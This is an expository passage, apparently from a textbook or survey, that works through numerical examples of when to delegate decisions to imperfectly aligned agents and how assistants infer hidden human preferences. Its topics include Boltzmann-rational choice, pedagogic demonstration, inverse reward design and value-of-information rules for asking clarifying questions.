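The welfare loss compares the agent's choice with the best possible one. Someone deciding whether to delegate needs to compare the agent's choice with the one she would make herself, which may also fall short of the best. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that she should weigh how closely the agent's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach).

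In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can look inside another box first, which rules out one of the four amounts. But he values a gain at the square root of its amount and a loss at minus the square root, so to him losing $400 is only twice as bad as gaining $100 is good.

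If Bob rules out the −$400, he opens the box, as Alice would want. He also opens it if he rules out the $25, although the remaining amounts then average −$25. Otherwise he leaves it shut. On average, Alice gets about $23 a box by leaving the decision to him. If he had the same information and her values, she would get about $29. She benefits from delegating because she gains more from his information than she loses from his odd values. Herrmann and colleagues think she would still benefit if she had to give Bob a $50 fee, but by their list of outcomes she would then lose about $2 a box.

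In a similar example, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Bob's own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's. Alice gets 2 on average if she always opens the box. An aligned Bob would get her 2.33, but the actual Bob gets her only 1.92, so she should make the decision herself. The misalignment is fairly mild in both examples, and whether Alice should let Bob decide depends on how much his extra information is worth.

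Delegating to an agent with more options can be worthwhile even when the agent is no better informed. Suppose Alice has access to three kinds of box and averages 0.67 per box if she chooses well, while Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.90. She should delegate to him even if he keeps up to 1.23 per box for himself. In principle, she should delegate even to someone who wants to minimise her payoff, if his worst option is better for her than her best one. But access to more options can also hurt her, because some of them may be much worse than her own.

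Delegating on a large scale can also change prices. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that when AI agents shop for people whose preferences they know imperfectly, those people get a worse bundle of goods at given prices, as if they had made the mistakes themselves. If the agents' errors are systematic, prices may also stop reflecting what people want. But Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which the errors change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers can end up better off overall despite the agents' mistakes. A loss calculated for one person at fixed prices doesn't include these price effects.

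### Why delegating everything is different

In the examples so far, Alice knows roughly what kind of decision she is handing over. Herrmann and colleagues also ask when she should be willing to delegate a decision no matter what it is. They prove that, under some technical conditions, she must agree with the agent almost completely. If she prefers one option to another after learning what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too.

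The proof constructs a decision that Alice shouldn't delegate if she and the agent could disagree. Suppose the agent might have some combination of beliefs and values such that, on learning of it, Alice would prefer option a while the agent would prefer option b. The agent is offered a choice between two packages. If it has those beliefs and values, one package gives a and the other gives b. Otherwise, both give the same thing. The agent takes the package with b. Alice expects to lose in the one case where the packages differ and gains nothing in the others, so she shouldn't delegate this decision.

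The office example shows how demanding this is. If θ is 0.58 and the assistant thinks it is 0.6, it makes 90 paperclips, which is what she wants. Any estimate above 5/9 would lead it to the same choice among its three options. But if it had to choose between 70 paperclips and 100 staples, it would make the paperclips, which are worth 40.6 to her, even though the staples are worth 42. Any error in θ, however small, leads to the wrong choice for some pair of options.

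She loses only 1.4 in that case, and it may never come up. Under the theorem, a single bad decision rules out an agent, no matter how rare it is or how little she loses by it, so failing the test is weak evidence against using an agent for ordinary work. Averaging the results over the decisions likely to arise is a more practical test, but it requires knowing which decisions those are, and they can change with what the agent is able to do. The case for tolerating misalignment is therefore stronger for an agent with a narrow job than for one that can find new things to do.

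### Inferring what an agent is optimising

Alice also has to know what Bob values, but nobody can look up an AI system's values. One approach is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the AI instead of the human, inferring its objective from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four language models that made medical diagnoses in four areas: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

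For each case, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Assuming that the model was Boltzmann-rational, they then estimated which costs for a false positive, a false negative, and a deferral would best explain its decisions. They reported only the ratios between these costs because the model's choices don't determine their scale.

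Without the option to defer, a decision-maker with probability p should diagnose the condition when

p × (cost of a false negative) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)

If a model starts to diagnose an illness when it puts the probability at 20%, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it believed the probability was 33% when it reported 20%, the ratio would be only two. The method therefore needs the model's beliefs as well as its choices. Yamin and colleagues found that adding about 10% noise to the reported probabilities changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5%.

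They also asked each model which costs it would use, both for the task in general and for particular cases. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs inferred from choices | Costs the model reported in general | Costs it reported for a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
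| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The models' own accounts mostly matched their behavior poorly. The models often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose those costs to fit the models' decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and any set of costs that assigns a low cost to deferring would fit that. The percentages are match rates, so they don't measure how much harm the unexplained decisions would do.

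When a prompt told the models which costs to use, their implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but some fell short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues then predicted how much each instruction would reduce the losses. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56 when they assumed the model had adopted the new costs exactly, and 0.91 when they used the costs the model seemed to have adopted. The models seem to have acted fairly consistently on objectives that only partly matched the ones they were given.

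The implied costs also changed when the prompt included the probability of illness. The models then acted as if deferring had a higher cost, although nobody had mentioned costs. An objective inferred under one prompt may therefore not apply under another, so an auditor should test an agent in the conditions where people will use it.

The same approach works for everyday purchases. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models travel dilemmas and inferred from their choices how much they would pay for features such as a view. One could likewise infer how many dollars a booking agent will spend to avoid an hour of layover and compare that with what the traveler would spend.

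All of these estimates assume that the agent has a stable objective. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests this assumption using a model's logits, the numbers that determine how likely it is to give each answer. Economists have to infer the equivalent numbers for people from their choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single utility function describes its preferences, and someone could drain its owner's money by charging a little for each swap. Hadfield and Koh think there is still too little evidence to treat language models as ordinary economic agents. In some experiments, models behave as if they maximize expected utility, while in others their preferences are neither stable nor easy to steer.

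### When the person's own choice is a mistake

So far, we have treated the human's own choice as the right answer, but people make mistakes, some of them systematic. Suppose θ is 0.2 and she chooses 90 staples nine times out of ten, but accidentally chooses 90 paperclips the tenth time. An assistant that makes each choice as often as she does, accidents included, matches her 82% of the time and loses 5.4 on average, while one that always makes staples matches her 90% of the time and loses nothing.

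Now suppose the cartons are confusingly labeled, and she picks the paperclips 60% of the time. The assistant gets its highest match rate, 60%, by always making paperclips. That loses her 54 every time, whereas choosing for herself would lose her 32.4 on average. Always making staples would lose her nothing, but the match rate would be only 40%.

Mistaken choices are rarely so easy to identify. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, where AI agents matched 71 to 74% of people's choices, some questions tested for a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, many people would take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but many of the same people would take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so nobody who maximizes expected utility would switch.

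Each time a subject showed such a pattern, the agents' match rate for that subject was three to four percentage points lower. Ellis and Huang call these patterns biases, but they also suggest that people who show them may have richer preferences that are harder to put into words. If someone values certainty for its own sake, for example, an agent that overrules her harms her. If the switch is a mistake, an agent that predicts it perfectly will repeat it for her. Even then, expected utility theory shows only that her two choices conflict, not which one she should change.

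Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) found a similar puzzle in *Choose Your Agent*, where people could use AI in negotiations. More people preferred an AI that advised them than one that negotiated for them, although delegating produced the highest welfare. They may have misjudged which would serve them better. They may also have wanted to stay in control, which a measure of negotiating gains doesn't include.

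One view is that the benchmark should be what the person would choose. Her choices are observable, and using them means nobody else decides what is good for her. What looks like a mistake may only be a preference the researcher left out. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked people and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories, and found that the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. An assistant with an imperfect match rate may still predict someone's choices better than other people would.

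For this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person choosing for herself maximizes her own welfare. An agent with the same options can therefore never do better than she would, so the measure can't count it as a gain when the agent saves her from an error. Yet in a trial described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), AI advice sometimes corrected people's choices, depending on the bias and on how the advice was presented. The trial gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US scenarios designed to trigger four biases, such as letting money already spent affect a decision. An assistant scored by how well it matched people's unaided choices would get a lower score for making these corrections.

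The other view is that the benchmark should be what she would choose if she were well informed and made no slips. Assistance games use this benchmark, since the reward depends on θ and her choices are only evidence about θ. But someone has to decide what counts as a slip, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* and the lemma about hidden rewards showed that choices alone can't settle that. Asking whether she would change her mind after seeing the consequences provides more evidence, but the way the assistant explains them could influence her answer. The Behavioural Insights Team also warns that AI can supply a plausible but wrong rationale for an unsound choice.

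The second benchmark is the better definition of serving someone, but an assistant should need good evidence before it treats her choice as a mistake. A misleading label is good evidence, because she would correct the choice herself as soon as she noticed, but a preference for certainty isn't. When the evidence is unclear, a researcher can calculate the loss under both benchmarks. If both losses are small, it hardly matters which benchmark is right. If the assistant's choice looks harmless under one and very harmful under the other, the assistant has a strong reason to ask her before it acts.

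## Inferring the hidden preference from what people do

An assistant can learn a good deal about a person before it asks her anything, because people with different preferences tend to do different things. To turn an action into a belief about θ, it needs a prior and a human model. From the human model it gets the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with a given θ would take that action. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the belief after the observation:

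P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

P(action) is the probability of the action averaged over every possible θ. Dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one.

### From one action to a belief

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the person in the office makes two items in any mix. She considers only her own two items and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

| Her action | Value if θ = 0.8 | Probability if θ = 0.8 | Probability if θ = 0.2 | Belief that θ = 0.8 afterward | The assistant makes |
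|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.6 | 54% | 16% | 77% | 90 paperclips |
| One of each | 1.0 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50 of each |
| Two staples | 0.4 | 16% | 54% | 23% | 90 staples |

If θ is 0.8, the exponentials of the three values are 4.95, 2.72 and 1.49, which add up to 9.16, so she makes two paperclips with probability 4.95/9.16, or 0.54. If θ is 0.2, two paperclips are worth only 0.4 to her, and the probability is 0.16. The two values of θ were equally likely at first, so after she makes two paperclips, the posterior probability that θ is 0.8 is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.16), or 0.77. The mean of θ rises from 0.5 to 0.66, which is above 5/9, so the assistant makes 90 paperclips.

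If θ is 0.8, an assistant that follows this rule produces 56.7 for her on average, because she sometimes makes one of each or two staples. It would have produced 50 without watching her and 72 if it had known θ. Observing her once closes a little less than a third of that gap.

Each time she makes two paperclips again, the odds on θ = 0.8 rise by a factor of 3.3, so its probability reaches 92% after the second time. The prior can outweigh a single observation. If the assistant had started 90% sure that she preferred staples, seeing her make two paperclips once would raise the probability of θ = 0.8 only to 27%, and it would still make staples.

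When she makes one of each, the assistant learns nothing, because both kinds of person do that equally often. An action is evidence only if people with different preferences would take it at different rates.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to tasks with many steps. The value of each action then includes the rewards that follow from it, and the likelihood of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Some early methods returned a single reward function that fitted the behavior. Bayesian methods, such as the one in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aim to recover the full posterior over reward functions, so the assistant also has a measure of its uncertainty.

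### Why a person who is watched should act differently

Now suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and she makes no mistakes. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two of whichever item she prefers. The assistant learns only whether θ is above or below ½. Its mean for θ becomes ¾ or ¼, so it makes 90 of the same item. Together they make 92 items, each worth the larger of θ and 1 − θ to her. That larger value averages ¾, so the expected joint reward is 92 × ¾, or 69.0.

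Suppose instead that she makes one of each whenever that is better for her, which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, by the earlier calculation. Together they then earn 51. The gain is 5 at θ = ½ and falls linearly to zero at both ends of the range. Plotted against θ, it forms a triangle with a base of 10/92 and a height of 5. The triangle's area is about 0.27, so the expected joint reward rises to about 69.3.

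The average gain of 0.27 is close to the maximum, since it would be only 0.006 higher if the assistant could see θ. Teaching helps in just 11% of cases here, because for most values of θ her natural choice already leads the assistant to the right choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that behaving like an expert isn't always the best response to an assistant that expects an expert. The person's teaching works even if the assistant expects her to act as though she were alone. If she made one of each, it would infer that θ is exactly ½ and still make 50 of each.

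They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulated navigation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half of the time, then the robot started from a random position and steered itself. The reward depended on how close the robot was to 3 or 10 known locations, each attractive or unpleasant. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to follow a path whose features resembled what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her preferences. In one example, this path visited both attractive areas.

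Across 500 randomly drawn preferences, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately after the teaching demonstrations. It did best when it expected the human to make some mistakes. If the robot expects perfection, many different preferences predict exactly the same path, so it can't use the path to tell them apart.

People do seem to teach in this way. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, first presented in 2016) gives the example of someone showing a beginner how to cook a chicken, who might make a point of washing her hands where the beginner can see. In the paper's model, a teacher prefers demonstrations that make the true reward function stand out from the alternatives. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 illustrate "even numbers" better than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit.

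In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of colored tiles. Each of three colors was either safe or took away two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to do the task, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The second group took detours over safe colors and looped back across them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. Both groups won about the same number of points. A standard algorithm, designed for people who are only doing the task, inferred the rewards more accurately from the second group's paths.

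### When each side reasons about the other

An assistant could also take the teaching into account when it interprets her actions. Researchers call a person *pedagogic* if she considers what the assistant will learn from her actions. They call an assistant *pragmatic* if it assumes she does this, and *literal* if it assumes she acts as she would if she were alone.

This looks circular, since what she should do depends on what the assistant will infer, which depends on what she would do. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, handle the circle with two equations that must hold together:

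P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, b) × b(θ)

Here b is the assistant's belief before her action a, and b′ is its belief afterward. Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, given what the assistant will do once it believes b′. The first equation models her as usually choosing actions that lead to good joint results, and the second describes how the assistant updates its belief on that assumption. Fisac and colleagues solve the equations backward from the last step of the task.

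Their test was a simulated kitchen. In one case, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. She waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added it, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. The literal robot sees the same actions and doesn't work it out. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

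| How reliably the human chooses well | Human acts as though alone, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the two columns, so the table doesn't show the effect of changing only one. The equations can also have more than one solution. For example, if a person has red and blue buttons to request red and blue objects, pressing the red button for a blue object works as long as both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious pairing, but their method doesn't select it.

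*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows what a literal assistant can't learn, however rational it assumes the person to be. She and a robot are finishing a structure that needs two more blocks, and each will place one. She wants either both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants both at the side has to place hers there. Someone who wants the mixed shape can place hers in either position, and a literal robot assumes she does each half the time. If the robot's initial probability for "both at the side" is p, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

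p / (p + ½(1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + p)

If p starts at 20%, it rises only to a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and she gets the wrong shape. She can't fix this by placing her block on top, because that would also be wrong for the shape she wants. If p starts anywhere below a third, no single move of hers can correct the robot.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have placed her block on top, because even a literal robot would then have understood her. It concludes that a block at the side means "both at the side". She loses nothing by signalling this way, because the mixed shape comes out the same whichever block goes first. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any game where every goal has its own distinguishing action and that action sacrifices no reward. The office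 game doesn't meet this condition, because the person gives up a little of her own output when she makes one of each to signal that she is nearly indifferent.

The danger is that she may not be using the code. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a ranking that holds in any game with a shared reward:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic human, literal assistant
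3. literal human, literal assistant
4. literal human, pragmatic assistant

The literal assistant is, by definition, the best partner for a literal human. A pedagogic human does at least as well with that assistant as a literal human does, because she adapts to it. So mistaking a pedagogic human for a literal one is never worse than the reverse.

In the block game with p = 20%, a pragmatic robot builds the right shape 100% of the time with a pragmatic human and 60% of the time with a literal one. A literal robot builds it 80% of the time with either. The pragmatic robot does worse with a literal human because, when she wants the mixed shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and the robot then misreads her. If more than half of the users know the code, the pragmatic robot does better overall. It also gives people with the less common preference a way to get what they want, which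 the literal robot never does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues similarly, against Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot leaves the person with more control whether or not its model of her is accurate.

Data from real people favor the literal robot. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment. The literal robot inferred the reward function at least as accurately as the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach, although its lead in that case wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot still beat the literal one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

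A model that predicted people's actions better didn't help the pragmatic robot either. Milli and Dragan prove that a human model can be better at predicting actions from preferences but worse at inferring preferences from actions. In their example, the less accurate model infers preferences better because its error happens to compensate for a wrong prior. So a builder should test a human model on how well it recovers known preferences, since the assistant will use it to infer preferences.

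### A written reward as evidence

Designers also reveal what they want when they write a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an assistant should treat a written reward as an observation about the true one. A designer usually has certain situations in mind and adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well in them. Their likelihood reflects this:

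P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in the test environment)

Suppose θ is again 0.2 or 0.8 with equal odds, and the builder of the office assistant can tell it to count only paperclips or only staples. She chooses paperclips. If she tested the assistant with all three of its usual options, this instruction led it to make 90 paperclips, worth 72 to her if θ is 0.8 and 18 if θ is 0.2. With β = 0.05, the probability that θ is 0.8 rises to 94%. But if the test machine could make only 50 of each, both instructions would have produced the same output, so her choice is no evidence about θ and the probability stays at 50%.

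The main experiment uses a grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. The robot then encounters lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behavior on the test maps, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was under its prior.

A robot that maximized its average reward would still ignore this uncertainty, for the same reason that the office assistant acts on the mean of θ. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is about zero, and the robot drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of reward functions from its posterior and choose the path that scored best under the worst of them. It entered the lava much less often than a robot that treated the written reward as correct. In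 a second test, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree on the test maps, and the robot preferred a target that both recognized.

The method worked less well when the robot first sorted each square into one of the three terrains the designer knew about. It sometimes classified lava as a target, and then nothing in the input to the inference showed that the terrain was new. Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as carefully as it avoids lava. The designers in these experiments were simulated, and a real designer's omissions may follow a pattern that the formula doesn't capture.

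A designer can supply more evidence of this kind by writing several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method treats each one as an observation of the same true reward. This is easier than finding one reward that works everywhere, and it leads to better results.

### Close decisions reveal more than easy ones

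The designer's reward in Lavaland gave no information about her preferences on lava because her tests never required a decision about it. Easy decisions are also uninformative, because people with different preferences make the same choice. Nobody would quarantine a traveler who has a perfectly reliable negative test for a dangerous disease, however they weigh public health against personal freedom. But if he has some symptoms and no test result, people will disagree, and we can infer from their decisions how they weigh the two.

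*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, preferences are easier to infer when people decide under uncertainty. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. An emergency doctor who minimizes expected loss treats a patient for a heart attack when the probability of one is at least c. If she treats patients at 25% and sends them home at 15%, c lies between the two, and observing her decisions for more patients in that range would narrow it down. If every patient's probability were 0 or 100%, doctors with very different values of c would all make the same decisions, so c could not be inferred from any number of them.

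To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do much better.

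The observer can sometimes infer c even if the doctor ignores some information, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, using the probabilities that those two measurements imply. If it doesn't know what she is ignoring, it can still find c under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs to see can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. An observer could also estimate c separately for insured and uninsured patients to check whether the doctor applies the same standard to both.

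These guarantees require the observer to know the probability of a heart attack in each case. They also require the doctor to maximize expected utility, which people who show the Allais pattern don't do.

### People who are still learning

Everything so far assumes that the person's behavior follows a fixed rule. But someone still finding out what she likes, like the person trying durian, changes her behavior as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone like this. The observer sees her actions but not her rewards, and makes a new estimate in every round.

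They consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner may behave in any way, as long as her average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks toward zero. The other kind chooses Boltzmann-rationally based on her current estimate of the rewards, which converges to the truth. She never stops making mistakes, because β stays fixed.

| What the observer wants to infer | No-regret learner | Learner converging to Boltzmann behavior |
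|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with her preferences would choose each option | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

"Guaranteed" means that the observer's average error shrinks toward zero, and "impossible" means that for some learners the error never shrinks toward zero. The results cover both a single repeated choice and tasks in which the situation changes.

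If the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can predict that her most recent action is the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this strategy's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1, so the observer improves as she does.

The impossibility proof is also short. Suppose she picks the first option in every round. She has no regret if only that option is worth anything, or if all the options are equally good. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long she is watched.

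An observer can learn more if it knows how the rewards are structured. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) infers how much a learning bidder values what it is bidding for, using what every other bid would have won and cost. Each possible value implies a certain amount of regret for the bids the bidder made. If the bidder's regret is small, only a narrow range of values fits those bids.

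The observer can use the Boltzmann learner's mistakes to infer how much more she values one option than another. In the office with θ = 0.8 and β = 1, she eventually makes two paperclips 54% of the time, one of each 30% and two staples 16%. The logarithm of 54/30 is about 0.6, which is how much more two paperclips are worth to her than one of each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method applies this calculation to the frequencies observed so far. It requires knowing β, and it fixes the sum of the rewards in advance, because adding the same amount to every option wouldn't change her behavior.

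If her own total error grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per round also approaches zero. But the bound applies only after she has tried every option, and it gets weaker the more rarely she picks her least favorite, because someone who hardly ever makes a mistake reveals little about the options she avoids.

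For a single repeated choice, the guarantee about values implies a guarantee about the best option. If every estimated value is within ε of the true value, the option that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the one that is actually best. The second guarantee has the same weakness as the first when some options are rare. The conjectured bounds don't have this weakness, but nobody has proved them.

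Knowing her best option may not be enough to help her, because the assistant's options can differ from hers. If she has learned to make two paperclips every time, θ could be 0.51 or 0.95, and with a uniform prior the assistant makes 90 paperclips either way. If θ is 0.51, the 90 paperclips are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. To tell these values of θ apart, the assistant has to see her make a different kind of choice, or ask her.

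## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

When a person's behavior doesn't make clear what she wants, the assistant can ask her. A question takes up her time, so the assistant has to weigh that time against how much it expects the answer to improve its choice. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the *value of information*. It is the expected reward from choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward from choosing now.

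With a uniform prior, the office assistant would make 50 of each if it asked nothing, worth 50 to her, and knowing θ exactly would add the 17.8 calculated earlier. It can get nearly all of that gain by asking which item she prefers. If she says staples, θ lies between 0 and 0.5 with a mean of 0.25, and the assistant makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average. The average is the same if she says paperclips, so asking adds 17.5. Learning θ exactly would then add only about 0.28, even though the assistant still can't tell someone who values only staples from someone who is almost indifferent. If each question lowers her payoff by 1, the assistant should ask this one and then start work.

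Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same rule to agents built on language models:

net value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now) − c

V is the expected reward of the best action under a belief, and c is the burden the question places on the user. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and it acts once no question has a positive net value.

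Apart from the time and effort it takes, asking a question can't have a negative value if the assistant interprets the answer correctly, because it could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. But if it misunderstands the answer, the person may end up worse off than if it hadn't asked.

Many agents instead ask questions until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues compare guessing an animal, where a right answer scores 1, with diagnosing an illness, where it scores 10. Suppose an agent is 80% sure in both cases and one question would settle the answer. Asking would raise the expected score by 0.2 in the animal game and by 2 in the diagnosis, so if the penalty for asking is 0.5, the agent should ask only about the illness. Across tests that also included flights and online shopping, this rule of asking only when the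 expected gain exceeds the penalty matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule has no threshold to tune, but somebody still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth compared with a minute of the user's time.

### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision

Another common approach is to ask whichever question should reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most. Researchers measure the reduction in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if the assistant can mostly guess it. In the office example, the number of bits is a poor guide to what a question is worth:

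| What the assistant knows | Question | Expected information | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is θ below 0.5? | 1 bit | 17.5 |
| Nothing | Is θ between 0.25 and 0.75? | 1 bit | 0 |
| θ is below 0.5 | Is θ below 0.25? | 1 bit | 0 |
| θ is below 0.5 | Is θ above 4/9? | 0.5 bits | 0.28 |

The question in the second row in effect asks whether her preference is mild. Whatever she says, the mean of θ stays at 0.5 and the assistant makes 50 of each. In the third row, it makes 90 staples after either answer. The last question provides half as much information but identifies the people who would be better off with 50 of each, so it gains all of the remaining value. An assistant that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty would ask the worthless third question instead, and it could keep halving the range of θ forever.

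*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows that choosing questions only by how much information they provide is a special case of the general rule. An assistant would choose this way if its only task were to become sure of the truth, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

The same problem turns up in practical planning. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which an agent has to question a human or simulated operator who knows facts missing from the records. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, while Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but doesn't affect it.

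News can also be bad without being useful. In a task about blending candy, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so an agent that didn't know the price would lose nothing by not asking.

Tang and colleagues tested four leading models. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't, so they were only slightly better at finding relevant facts than irrelevant ones. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The test is somewhat harder than real life because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, while a real dispatcher might well answer "Is there anything else I should know?"

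A useful question must also be one the person can answer reliably. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If the assistant asks her to choose between one staple and one paperclip, she picks the item she prefers only 65% of the time, because so little is at stake. With ten of each, she does so 99.8% of the time. The assistant can't predict her answer to either question, but the first is worth 2.9 and the second 21.9.

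*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) studied robots that learn by showing people pairs of movements and asking which they prefer. A popular method at the time chose pairs that were almost indistinguishable. When the robot instead chose the pairs it expected to learn the most from, allowing for people's mistakes, the questions were easier and it learned faster. It also stopped asking once it expected to learn too little from another question to justify asking it.

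### Asking first, or acting and being corrected

Sometimes the assistant can skip the question, act on its best guess and let the person correct it. Suppose she asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the assistant is 70% sure that she means the 1947 film and not the 1994 remake. A right answer is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant gets only one try, answering now is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9.

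If she can correct a wrong answer with a loss of only 0.1, answering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.97, which is better than asking. This is because she needs to make a correction only when the assistant is wrong, whereas she would have to respond to a question every time. If a correction meant a loss of 0.5, answering now would be worth 0.85 and the assistant should ask. If the assistant had already bought a nonrefundable ticket, a correction would come too late to help.

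REVOIR, a method that *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduced in September 2026, has a language model make this comparison at every turn. The reward is a goal reward, which depends on the user's hidden intent, minus costs that the assistant knows. For example, the user can set how many words she is willing to read and write per message. REVOIR then works as follows:

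1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to one, serve as its belief.
2. It drafts an answer and rates it under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus costs, is the value of acting. If the user can correct the answer, the model adds what it expects to gain from a second try.
3. For each possible question, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the hypothesized intents, updates its belief, and works out how good its next answer would be. The average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
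4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts.

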